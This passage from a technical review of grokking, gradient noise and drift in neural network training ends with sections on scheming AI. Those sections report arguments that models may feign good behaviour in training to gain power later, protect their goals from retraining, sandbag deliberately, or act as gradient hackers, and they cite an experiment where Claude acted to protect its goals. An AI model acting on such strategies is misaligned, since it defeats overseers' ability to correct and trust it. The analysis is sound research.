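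The theory covers only one layer with one attention head that reads its answer at a fixed position. It also assumes, without proof, that the later layers will find the general rule once attention has settled. Attention can't be the general cause of the delay, because Musat's two-layer networks grok without it. The theory does add a case where the training loss must rise a little before new structure can form, because the gradient comes from the error.

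### Grokking without weight decay

If weight decay were the only source of direction, grokking should disappear without it. It did disappear in Nanda and colleagues' main experiment, but Boursier and colleagues list several studies in which grokking still occurred. They also cite a finding by Lyu and co-authors that the transition comes much later and is less sharp without weight decay.

These cases mostly involve classification, where the leftover gradient alone can direct the change. For two classes, the cross-entropy on an example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the right class's logit minus the other's. The loss is 0.0067 at m = 5 and 0.000045 at m = 10, so training can keep lowering it by widening the margins. The examples with the smallest margins contribute most of the gradient, and over a long time this can change which features the network uses. This is slow descent rather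 than drift along a set of minima, because the loss has no minimum at any finite weights.

The easiest way to widen the margins is to make all the weights larger, which leaves every prediction the same but weakens the gradient for everything else. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) describes a method that removes the component of the gradient along the weights, which drives this growth, and reports that networks then generalise much faster. The rest of the gradient still comes from the loss, and the method doesn't need weight decay to keep the weights from growing.

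Thilak and co-authors proposed in 2022 that slingshots, sudden instabilities that occur with optimisers such as Adam, can cause grokking without explicit regularisation. Many of Nanda and colleagues' one-layer networks grokked without slingshots, so slingshots are not necessary when weight decay is present.

With squared error the gradient can vanish, and Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. The matrix reconstruction experiment looks like an exception, since label noise alone caused the delayed improvement on new measurements. The noise-driven push had the same role there as weight decay has in the adder. This experiment is the best candidate for grokking caused by noise, but the motion was again directed, and it produced a simpler matrix.

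### Changing the noise during grokking

Randomness can also replace weight decay in modular addition. Nanda and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off a random selection of hidden units at every step. With a fifth or half of the units off, all three runs grokked. But dropout doesn't only add noise to training. It also changes the average loss, because the network has to do well with units missing, and this favours computations spread over many units. Sums of cosines explained 71 to 74 per cent of the variation in the networks' outputs with a fifth of the units off, and 86 to 89 per cent with half off, compared with 95 per cent in the main network.

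In *Grokfast*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024) treated the gradient on each weight as a signal over time and amplified its slow-varying component. Generalisation came more than 50 times sooner. They associate the fast-varying component with overfitting. If a random walk had to find the general solution, amplifying the steady part of the gradient should not have helped so much, although some of the gain may come from taking larger steps.

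*A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (Luo, Gagné and colleagues, 2026) includes noise and weight shrinkage in the same model. In this model, the weights start on an outer shell, move to a smaller shell where the network memorises, and then reach a core near the centre where it generalises. The theory predicts that as the ratio of learning rate to batch size grows, the distance from the centre at which the network first memorises shrinks and then increases again. Networks trained on a task about permutations showed this U-shaped curve when the learning rate varied. Noise can therefore change the point from which the weights move to the core after memorising. But all these runs also used a penalty on large weights, which supplied the inward pull, and changing the learning rate alters the step size as well as the noise.

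The order of the examples can matter even when everything else is the same. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) attributes the entire delay in its own grokking experiment to data ordering. Each batch moves the weights to the point where the next batch's gradient applies, so with a suitable order the updates can add up to a consistent push, while with a random order they mostly produce noise. The paper notes that this mechanism can't fully explain grokking. Gromov observed grokking in 2023 under full-batch gradient descent, where there are no separate batches to order, and other researchers have found it in kernel machines, which do not learn by SGD.

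## What changes when gradient noise is removed or added?

Most of the networks in the previous sections were small enough for theorists to analyse. With larger networks, experimenters can train copies with different amounts of gradient noise and compare what they learn. The simplest way to vary the noise is to change the batch size, since larger batches give less noisy gradients.

### Fresh data and repeated data

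In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) varied the batch size while training the image classifiers ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m (a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with five million images) and ConvNext-T on ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2-small on C4 (a collection of web text). They trained each network either online or for many epochs on a small subset of the data, such as 50,000 images from CIFAR-5m or about 100 million tokens from C4. The online ImageNet runs only approximated online training, since they made ten passes through the data with random changes to the images.

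Vyas and colleagues compared the runs after equal numbers of steps. When the data repeated, large batches lowered the test loss faster at first, but their loss then levelled off and the small-batch runs reached a lower one. In online training, the small-batch runs' loss stayed higher throughout. For a given number of examples, though, small batches still reached a lower loss in the ResNet-18 experiment.

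When data repeat, a push that doesn't lower the training loss can still improve performance on new examples, as it did in the matrix reconstruction problem. With fresh data, lowering the training loss already improves performance on new examples, so such a push seems less useful. This explanation is incomplete, though, because a little weight decay improved the test loss in online training on CIFAR-5m.

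*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found a similar advantage for small batches in larger language models trained repeatedly on one billion tokens. Min tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for each batch size. The best validation loss for a model with 1.5 billion weights was 2.977 with batches of 64 sequences and 3.124 with batches of 512. Models with 153 million and 474 million weights also did best with batch sizes near 64.

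Min considers gradient noise a likely cause of the advantage. Late in training, the large-batch model had lower training loss but higher validation loss, so it wasn't behind simply because it had taken fewer steps. Adding other forms of regularisation raised the best batch size for the two smaller models to 128, as if less noise was now needed. But batches of 16 led to more overfitting than batches of 64, even though their gradients are noisier. Min also added structured noise to large-batch gradients, with no clear or consistent benefit.

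### The golden path

Vyas and colleagues considered two possible reasons why low-noise runs do better in online training. Noise might lead a network to worse solutions than a low-noise run finds. Or high-noise and low-noise runs might follow the same route, with noise only slowing progress and raising the loss along the way. They call the second possibility the golden path hypothesis. The golden path is the route that noise-free gradient descent would take.

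GPT-2-small was trained with batches of 64 for 2,880 steps, 60 per cent of the run, and then with batches of 512 to reduce gradient noise. The learning rate stayed constant and there was no weight decay. After the switch, the loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a network that had used batches of 512 from the start, but some steps behind. ResNet-18 joined the low-noise curve without any lag. Switching to smaller batches instead made the loss jump and then follow the curve of a noisier run.

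The sudden drop resembles what happens in the river-valley picture when a lower learning rate stops the weights bouncing between the walls. The optimiser may explain the shift. GPT-2-small used Adam, which divides each step by a typical gradient size that includes the noise. Suppose a weight has a steady gradient of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 7. Its average step is about 0.14 times the learning rate. A batch eight times as large raises that to about 0.37 times. Noise can therefore slow a network trained with Adam even at a fixed learning rate. ResNet-18 used SGD with momentum, which does not divide its steps this way.

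Vyas and colleagues also compared the networks' predictions directly, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If one network gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives each 0.5, the distance is 0.2. After a network switched to large batches, its distance from a low-noise network with the same loss was about the same as the distance between two low-noise networks with different seeds. A network that stayed noisy was further from the low-noise network. The CIFAR-5m result was the same when all the networks began with identical weights.

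Vyas and colleagues say that the golden path hypothesis fails when training repeats the data. It also fails for the weights themselves, partly because networks can have the same neurons in a different order or different dead neurons. They also cite a toy landscape in which noise helps the weights escape from a sharp minimum. Their one theorem shows that, for a quadratic loss with noise that is equally strong everywhere, the weights averaged over many runs follow the noise-free path exactly. But these assumptions rule out the noise-driven push. Corlouer and colleagues regard their results on linear networks as compatible with the hypothesis, and say that the conditions under which it holds still need clarifying.

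The GPT-2 runs were also short, at 4,800 steps each. Ignoring constant factors, motion along a minimum-loss set takes 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate. At the runs' learning rate of 0.0006, that is about 2.8 million steps. Noise therefore had little time to push the networks along such a set, so the experiment is better evidence about noise during ordinary learning than about a long period of drift.

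### Similar functions and different circuits

Networks whose predictions match closely may still contain different circuits. The distance between predictions is an average over ordinary text, so an ability that affects one token in a thousand can change it by at most 0.001. Networks can also implement the same function in different ways, as in the identity networks whose layers rotated their representations differently in each run. Vyas and colleagues used the difference between two seeds as their benchmark. If different seeds usually produce different circuits with similar outputs, noise could do so too without increasing the distance.

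Comparing circuits is also difficult. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applied two circuit-finding methods to the same language models and tasks. The overlap between the two methods' circuits, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.23. By contrast, the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Someone who used a different method on each network could easily mistake a difference between methods for an effect of noise.

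*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studied the attention heads of the induction circuit, which is easier to identify by what it does than some other circuits are. Batch sizes ranged from 4 to 512, so the variance of the gradient noise differed by a factor of 128. The heads formed at every batch size, and only the timing changed. The few configurations in which they failed to form had very short contexts or too little repetition in the text. This supports the golden path more directly than similar predictions do, at least for one common circuit.

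Weaker support comes from *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), which continued the pretraining of a Pythia model with 160 million weights on an invented set of categories. With batches of either 32 or 1,024 sequences, the model was best at recalling facts it had seen, worse at extending them to other members of a category, and worst at extending them across categories. The sizes of these effects were less stable than their order.

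### Training on the full batch

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed minibatch sampling altogether. They trained ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at every step and tried to match the accuracy of SGD with batches of 128. At first they kept the settings that suited SGD, and accuracy fell by 20 percentage points.

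| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Full batch, longer, with clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Full batch, longer, with clipping and gradient penalty | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Most of the 20-point gap between full-batch training and SGD had little to do with noise. The first full-batch run used each image as often as SGD did but updated the weights only 300 times. Training for longer and clipping, which limits the length of each step, recovered about 18 of the 20 points. Clipping helped because full-batch training at these learning rates is unstable, with sudden spikes in the loss.

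An explicit penalty and a higher learning rate added the last two points, though the higher learning rate did not help without the penalty. The penalty was the extra term from the entropic loss, which Geiping and colleagues computed over fixed blocks of images and added to the loss.

The experiment therefore removes the randomness of SGD but deliberately keeps the bias that the noise produces, by using a penalty. People who credit noise with selecting good solutions can cite the penalty as support. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD made no significant difference, as expected if SGD already had the same bias.

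The result is much stronger evidence against undirected drift. In the main full-batch runs, random cropping and flipping of the images still supplied some noise. Geiping and colleagues removed this too by making ten altered copies of each image in advance and training on all of them at every step. Once its starting weights were set, this network had no random motion, and it reached 95.11 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.20 per cent for SGD on the same enlarged data set. Gradient descent can therefore build the features needed for this level of accuracy without a random walk.

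Two smaller comparisons also suggest that randomness itself isn't what helps. SGD still reached 95.25 per cent accuracy when it used its minibatches in the same order every epoch, and most of the small drop came from a normalisation layer that benefits from shuffling. In the original 300-step setting, adding simple random noise to the full gradient lowered accuracy to 61 per cent, while scaling the gradient by random factors raised it only to 79 per cent.

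The study measured accuracy and the shape of the loss landscape, so the networks may still have differed internally. Weight decay also remained in the training loss and could have organised the features in both kinds of network. An experiment that varies only the noise can't rule that out.

### Early noise and late noise

If noise affects which solution a network finds, it might do so mainly early in training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues developed a test for this in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random data order and image alterations. They then measured the error at points along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the error rose less than two percentage points above the average error of the two final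 networks, they called the original network stable to SGD noise.

All but the smallest network were unstable at the start. Copies of the others made before training began ended up with such different weights that averaging them produced a network that did no better than guessing. ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10, became stable after 3 per cent of training, and VGG-16 after 1.5 per cent. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 became stable after 20 per cent of training and Inception-v3 after 16 per cent, measured on test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point Frankle and colleagues tested.

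Copies made later have less time to move apart, which could produce the same pattern. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained every copy of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full length and restarted the learning-rate schedule. The results were indistinguishable from the original ones. So in these two networks, stability depended on what the network had already learned, not on how much training was left.

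*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) looked more closely at the earliest steps of training. Perturbations as small as 0.01 per cent of a network's weights at the start led to large barriers between the final networks. The same perturbations had much less effect once training was 0.5 per cent complete. Their direction hardly mattered, so almost any small disturbance at the start can have this effect, and gradient noise has no special role.

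This means the randomness that matters most comes well before the network reaches minimum loss, when a strong gradient can still build on the differences it creates. That agrees with the freezing of digit classifiers described earlier. Late noise can still move weights within a connected region, though, and such movement can change the network's function. The three-weight adder, for example, changed its function while moving in a straight line with no barrier in training error.

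Language models also seem to need little noise late in pretraining to reach a low loss. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) increased the batch size during training. After the final phase, the loss was 0.005 lower than with small batches throughout, and the model had taken 43 per cent fewer steps. Using large batches from the beginning led to a worse final loss, but that run took 75 per cent fewer steps than the small-batch run, so the lower noise may not be the reason.

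### Do different seeds learn different abilities?

A random seed usually sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Nearly every run went through similar phases of training, and measures of how well the models represented parts of speech, names and other linguistic categories followed similar paths. Two of the fifty runs were clear outliers, and both had spikes in the loss.

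The models' individual answers were less alike. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If all four options are equally common, two models choose the same option on about 62 per cent of questions. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ considerably in which questions they get right. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also found that four small language models had very similar large-scale internal organisation but differed in some details.

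The differences are much larger for some abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The training questions fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and one based only on word order. They trained a six-layer model with 80 random seeds. On test sentences that distinguished the rules, most of the trained models scored close to 100 per cent, but some scored close to 0 because random differences had led them to learn the word-order rule.

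Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, then trained it further on news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up a tenth of the data, some of the 80 runs learned the answer format and others almost never produced a valid answer. The training loss showed no such split, so an average over all the data would not have revealed it. Similar loss curves, or even similar average predictions, are therefore limited evidence about the effects of noise.

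Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They used Pythia models of the same five sizes, with ten seeds each. All the models with 160 million or more weights learned to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never did, and the other smaller ones learned it at widely different times.

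For each ability, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint and inserted them into the preceding checkpoint. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the rest of the network could already use these patterns before the ability appeared. They chose the heads by their effect on the same example used to measure the recovery, so the result looks somewhat stronger than it is. Still, the result agrees with the experiments on plateaus in which learning where to attend caused most of the delay.

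"Randomly" in their title refers to variation between runs, which doesn't require a random search during training. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that extra attention heads help because each head searches for a useful pattern. But more heads also provide more random starting patterns for the gradient to strengthen, which would have the same effect without any search. None of these language-model studies repeated the sparse parity test that counted against a search, in which runs started from the same weights but used different batches. Zhao and colleagues do cite Dodge and co-authors, who fine-tuned language models and found that starting weights and data order contributed equally to variation in performance.

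Variation across seeds therefore limits the golden path more than variation across batch sizes does. Random differences can decide whether a model acquires an ability, but they seem to do so while the model is still learning. None of these results show a fully trained model gaining a new ability by drifting at constant loss.

### Separating noise from everything else

Changing the batch size usually changes something besides gradient noise. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, compared batches of 4 to 256 examples with a fixed total number of examples. The loss was lowest at 64. But the models with small batches took many more steps, and all the models used the same learning rate, so the report rightly attributes the result to combinations of batch size and learning rate. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the effect of noise alone.

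When the batch size is increased, the learning rate is often raised in proportion so that fewer steps cover the same distance. This leaves the ratio η/B unchanged, so it doesn't help if the aim is to remove noise. It may also fail to preserve performance. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) analysed a noisy quadratic loss and found that the right adjustment depends on each direction's curvature and noise. It then raised the batch size sixteenfold partway through pretraining language models. Keeping small-batch updates in only the sharpest 0.001 per cent of directions removed up to 59.5 per cent of the resulting gap in loss, while keeping them in an equal number of random directions barely helped. Much of the effect of batch size therefore came from steep directions, where the weights can't drift far.

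Raising the learning rate increases both step size and noise, and their effects can cancel out. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) varied learning rate (η) and batch size (B) in small networks with a memory, and fitted a formula for how readily they escaped an early state in which they couldn't solve their task. Larger steps helped, with a coefficient of 3.04, while noise, measured by η²/B, hindered, with a coefficient of −1.65. Because the noise term squares the learning rate, the learning rate's total effect was 3.04 − (2 × 1.65), or about −0.26. An experimenter who varied only the learning rate would have concluded that neither step size nor noise mattered much.

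The total effect of weight decay also depends on the number of steps. If decay removes 0.01 per cent of a weight at each step, a weight that the gradient doesn't maintain falls to 2 per cent of its original size in 40,000 steps. With batches eight times as large and the same number of examples, there are only 5,000 steps, and 61 per cent of the weight remains. The large-batch network could keep many unused parts for this reason alone.

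A cleaner experiment would train several copies from the same checkpoint, changing only the batch size and keeping the learning rate, weight decay and number of steps fixed. The comparison should also be run without weight decay. Adam rescales each weight's step by an amount that depends on gradient noise, so experiments with Adam would have to hold that rescaling fixed too. Each condition needs runs with several data orders, so that differences between noise levels can be compared with differences within one level. A test of drift must start from a checkpoint already at a minimum, where full-batch training should leave the loss unchanged. The experimenter would then use the same circuit-finding method on every copy to check whether it meets the standard for a new computation. None of the experiments above combines all these controls.

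## Can drift alter later learning or behaviour that training does not test?

Even if drift never builds a circuit itself, it might move the weights to a point from which the gradient can build new structure. It might also change how a network behaves in situations its training data don't cover, because the loss doesn't measure that behaviour.

### Neutral mutations and plateaus

Biologists have argued about the first possibility since the 1930s. A neutral mutation doesn't affect an organism's chances of surviving and reproducing, but it can change which later mutations are useful. Suppose a protein needs two changes to gain a new function, and the first has no effect by itself. If a lineage has picked up the first change by chance, selection favours the second as soon as it appears.

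*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) recounts that the geneticist Sewall Wright thought selection alone would leave a population stuck on a local peak or a flat plateau. He thought the population would need genetic drift, the random change in how common each variant is, to move on. His rival Ronald Fisher thought drift mattered little and that large populations adapt through steady selection on the variation they already contain.

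This debate is relevant to neural networks only if mutation and selection resemble training. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove that they do when mutations are small. Their procedure adds a random number to every weight of a single network. It keeps the change if the loss doesn't rise, and otherwise keeps it with probability e^(−βΔU), where ΔU is the rise in loss and β sets how strict the selection is. With small mutations, the weights x follow

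dx/dt = −(βσ²/2)∇U + noise,

where U is the loss and σ is the typical size of a mutation. The procedure never computes a gradient, but it rejects uphill changes more often than downhill ones, so the average step points downhill. With a slope of 1, β = 1 and σ = 0.1, the average step is 0.005 and the random part is about 0.1. The downhill movement overtakes the random movement after about 400 steps.

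Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, find a similar link between SGD and a method that tries many random changes and keeps the best. As the number of tries grows, the chosen change approaches an SGD step, provided the gradient isn't zero.

The resemblance fails on the plateaus that Wright had in mind. Mutations change every weight by the same typical amount, and the procedure accepts all of them on a plateau, so the weights drift freely. Minibatch noise, by contrast, is weak in flat directions and disappears where no example has a gradient. The resemblance is closest on slopes, where the gradient would move the weights anyway. Training with artificial noise of equal strength in every direction matches evolution more closely than training with minibatch noise does.

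Grimmer also disputes Wright's claim about plateaus, using a maze of possible genotypes. Fitness is constant in the corridors and zero at the walls, and the only exit leads to a region of higher fitness. Mutation spreads each generation's offspring a little in every direction, and those that stray into the walls die. The population gradually fills the corridors until it reaches the exit. Grimmer's equation describes a population so large that chance averages out, so it escapes at a predictable time without genetic drift.

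The first lineage to escape still reached the point of escape by chance. Grimmer proves that an asexual population can evolve predictably even though each of its lineages drifts at random, so the two descriptions are equivalent.

A single network in training corresponds to one lineage, so it can't rely on a population to explore the maze. Suppose a corridor is 100 steps long and closed at one end. A random walker that starts at the closed end needs 10,000 steps on average to reach the other, while the fastest of a million walkers typically needs about 400. A large network is in an even worse position because it has thousands of flat directions, and a random walk in that many dimensions can continue indefinitely without coming near any particular place.

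Kucharavy and colleagues tested whether networks at flatter minima are better at learning something new. In evolutionary theory, a flat fitness peak means that an organism tolerates neutral drift, and they suggest that a flat minimum similarly reflects redundant features. They trained small image classifiers on eight of the ten digits in MNIST and then introduced the other two. The networks at flatter minima were more robust to noisy images, but their only advantage in the second phase came from better performance on the digits they had already been trained on. These networks differed in dropout and batch size, and some in width, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of drift. It does count against the idea that flat minima are generally good starting points for further learning.

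### Moving the weights and resuming training

A more direct test is to move a network's weights without changing its loss, and then continue training. In the two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the points (0.71, 0.71) and (5, 0.1) both have a product of about 0.5 and a loss of 0.125. Under small steps, the loss falls at a rate proportional to the squared length of the gradient, which is 0.25 at the first point and 6.25 at the second. The loss therefore falls 25 times faster at the second point, although the network computes the same function at both.

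Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization*, turned this into a training method. At chosen points in training, the method searches for weights with the same loss but a steeper gradient, then jumps directly to them. In a linear network, it can multiply one layer by an invertible matrix and the next by that matrix's inverse. For nonlinear networks with invertible activation functions, Zhao and colleagues derived a similar transformation that also depends on the data.

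They tried it on a three-layer network that classified MNIST digits, making the moves just after the first pass through the data. The training loss then fell much faster than under ordinary SGD, but the network began to overfit earlier and its validation accuracy was slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that steep regions may contain sharp minima that don't generalise well.

Unlike drift, the method moves the weights to chosen points. In the two-weight network, minibatch noise and weight decay both push the weights towards the balanced point, which has the smallest gradient for a given product of the weights. On their own, these processes would slow later learning, although a higher learning rate could compensate.

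Zhao and colleagues also prove that only rotating the weights doesn't change the length of the gradient, and so doesn't speed up learning. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's linear network, drift only rotated the hidden representations. If that network then learned a new task by plain gradient descent, its path would be a rotated copy of the one it would have taken without drift, and the drift wouldn't change its outputs at any step. This wouldn't hold for Adam, which rescales each weight separately, or for drift that isn't a pure rotation.

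*Neural Teleportation* (2020) reports that random function-preserving moves made before training sped up gradient descent, and that a single move halfway through could also help. The two-weight network suggests why. Starting from the balanced point, multiplying one weight by any factor and dividing the other by it makes the gradient larger, so even a random factor speeds up learning. But such a move changes the weights a lot at once, whereas drift along flat directions is slow.

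In a second paper, *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2023) tested whether these moves affect performance on new data. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, moved the weights once after 20 passes through the data, and resumed training. Moving to a flatter point slightly lowered the validation loss, but moving to a sharper one had no effect.

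A different property, how strongly the set of equal-loss points itself bends, had a larger effect. The hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, for example, bends most at (1, 1) and is almost straight at (10, 1/10). Moving to points where the set bent more led to a lower validation loss, and moving to points where it bent less led to a higher one. This is still weak support for the idea that drift prepares a network for later learning, because the destinations were chosen rather than reached by drift, and the later learning followed the gradient. Across 100 separately trained networks on each of three data sets, the correlation between bending and validation loss was also weak, between −0.05 and −0.23.

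The moves kept the loss constant only on the batch used to calculate them, and Zhao and colleagues note that the resulting errors act somewhat like a restart of training. The evidence also comes from small networks. *Continual Optimization with Symmetry Teleportation for Multi-Task Learning* (2025) reports only a few studies of the method, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) treats its use on larger models as future work. None of these experiments let a network drift at random along its minimum-loss set and then measured how well it learned something new.

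### Goals as a free parameter

Drift can also change untested behaviour without any later learning, because networks whose outputs differ only outside the training data have the same loss, as with the three-weight adder.

The forum essay *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* applies this to the goals of very capable AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward. Suppose a model understands it is in training and has a goal it could pursue afterwards, such as making paperclips. If it earns a low reward, training will change it and perhaps its goal too. So it has a reason to earn as much reward as it can, as does a model with almost any other long-term goal. If all these models behave identically in training, the reward can't favour one goal over another. In the essay's terms, there is "zero gradient around the goal-contents",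 and the goal is a free parameter.

The essay concludes that training will produce a capable system with a more or less random goal, though perhaps with a bias towards goals that are simple to describe. An early goal probably won't survive, because further training may replace the system's whole architecture with a better one that stores its goals elsewhere. The essay therefore attributes the randomness mainly to the gradient repeatedly rebuilding the system around its goals, rather than to drift along a minimum-loss set.

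A zero gradient also doesn't imply that a goal will drift. If the weights that encode the goal don't affect the model's behaviour on any training example, minibatch noise can't move them, just as it couldn't move w₃ in the earlier example. The goal would then stay fixed, even though changing it wouldn't raise the training loss.

Reinforcement learning does allow drift in preferences that affect behaviour but not reward. Suppose two actions earn the same reward. In the simplest version of the method, each update makes the action the model has just taken more likely. The average change is zero, but each update favours one action or the other, so the model's preference drifts. A common refinement subtracts the average reward from each action's reward before the update. In this example both actions then score zero, and the drift stops.

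### Would a goal stay fixed?

Joe Carlsmith discusses the same problem in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. One reason a model might do this is to protect its goals from being changed. In the strongest version of this idea, which Carlsmith calls the crystallization hypothesis, a model's goals stop changing altogether once it seeks reward for strategic reasons. The reasoning is that the model already uses its abilities in the way that best earns reward, so changing its goals would not increase reward, and SGD will only improve the abilities.

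Carlsmith doubts this, partly because goals and abilities may not be separate. In one thought experiment, an altruist agrees to stack bricks for a million years in exchange for money to give away. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce good stacking. Even if the altruist always tries to stack well, they will probably come to love bricks, because the habits and tastes that make someone good at a task are hard to separate from what they value. Such a change would be a side effect of the gradient improving the model's abilities, so it wouldn't be drift.

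Another objection, which Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, is closer to drift. If a model that wants paperclips and a model that wants staples would both seek reward for the same strategic reason, the reward does not prevent training from turning one into the other. The goal could then "float around", or change under other influences such as regularisation, as long as it still gave the model a reason to seek reward. Weight decay, one form of regularisation, would move the goal in a consistent direction.

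A goal may stop being free to drift if the model expects it to drift. A model that expects training to replace its goal with one it doesn't care about has less reason to protect the goal by earning reward. Carlsmith guesses that a paperclip-seeking model that knew this would not try to protect its goal this way. The goal would then affect the reward, so the gradient on it would no longer be zero.

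A model might also try to keep its goal from drifting by deliberately performing badly whenever it detected that the goal had changed. Its reward would then depend on which goal it had. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard, because the model would have to detect even tiny changes in its own goal, and training could remove the check.

### How much slack does gradient descent leave?

*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), an essay from the AI company Conjecture, argues that gradient descent leaves very little room for mechanisms that don't help reduce the loss. The essay is about gradient hackers, hypothetical parts of a network that steer training towards their own objectives.

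If such a part (the hacker) makes another part of the network produce wrong outputs, gradient descent calculates how each weight involved contributes to the error and changes them all at once. This weakens the hacker's internal workings, its inputs and its connections to the other part, and makes the other part less sensitive to the hacker's output. Every hacker weight that affects the loss through a differentiable path is exposed to these updates. Lowering the loss later can't protect the hacker if it raises the loss now, because each update depends only on the slope of the loss at the current weights.

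The essay contrasts this with genetic algorithms and with samplers that accept or reject random changes. These methods need only find some change that lowers the loss, so harmful behaviour in one part of a network could persist if another part compensated for it. Whitelam and colleagues' result narrows this contrast, because their procedure is such a sampler, and it follows gradient descent on average when mutations are small. The remaining differences are the sampler's extra noise and the possibility of larger mutations.

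Conjecture makes an exception for extremely flat regions, where unwanted machinery could survive, "potentially persisting over an entire training run". If the loss has a curvature of 0.000001 in some direction and the learning rate is 0.001, plain gradient descent needs about 700 million steps to halve a displacement in that direction. The essay suggests that methods that adjust for curvature would remove this protection. It lists other gaps, including limits on the size of updates and errors that cancel out across the examples in a batch.

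The argument applies to supervised training on independent examples. In reinforcement learning, a model's actions influence the data it learns from, so it has another way to affect training. The essay relies on reasoning and on failed attempts to build gradient hackers by hand. Its author acknowledges that the attempts may have failed for lack of creativity.

The slack argument and the free-parameter argument are compatible. Gradient descent removes machinery in proportion to how much it raises the loss. The slack argument therefore gives no reason to expect a goal's content to stay the same if the goal leaves the loss unchanged. Unused machinery can still be lost where the loss is flat, because weight decay can shrink parts that the task doesn't need and noise tends to simplify networks.

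### Changing a goal and building a mechanism

Changing a model's goal from making paperclips to making staples is a much smaller change than creating a system that pursues goals. A model that already plans has circuits that represent outcomes, compare them and choose actions. Its goal may change if one stored representation changes while the rest of these circuits stay the same. This could greatly alter behaviour while adding almost no new structure, in the sense used earlier.

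Assembling the machinery is much harder for a random process. Suppose a new mechanism works only if 30 weights all have the right sign, and having only some of them right brings no benefit. A random setting of those weights would work about once in a billion tries. An extremely flat region lets an existing mechanism survive longer, but it doesn't make a random process any more likely to assemble a new one.

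The free-parameter essay itself attributes a system's abilities to the gradient. It cites the steady growth of the general solution in grokking as evidence that gradient descent can find even distant solutions. According to the essay, the content of the goal is the only thing the gradient does not control.

There is very little direct evidence about drifting goals. The free-parameter essay mentions an experiment in which the language model Claude behaved strategically to protect its goals, but reinforcement learning changed them anyway. Because the reward worked against those goals, the experiment shows that training can overcome a model's resistance. It doesn't show that goals drift when they have no effect on the reward. Carlsmith's discussion relies on thought experiments. Zhao and colleagues' moves changed performance on new images, but their networks only classified images and had no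 goals in this sense.

Testing the idea would require a model whose reward had stopped improving. An experimenter could train copies of it on different batches, as in the tests of spreading along flat directions. This test would compare the copies' choices in situations that training never covered, rather than their weights. If the choices spread apart in no consistent direction while reward and behaviour in training stayed the same, that would be evidence of drift.
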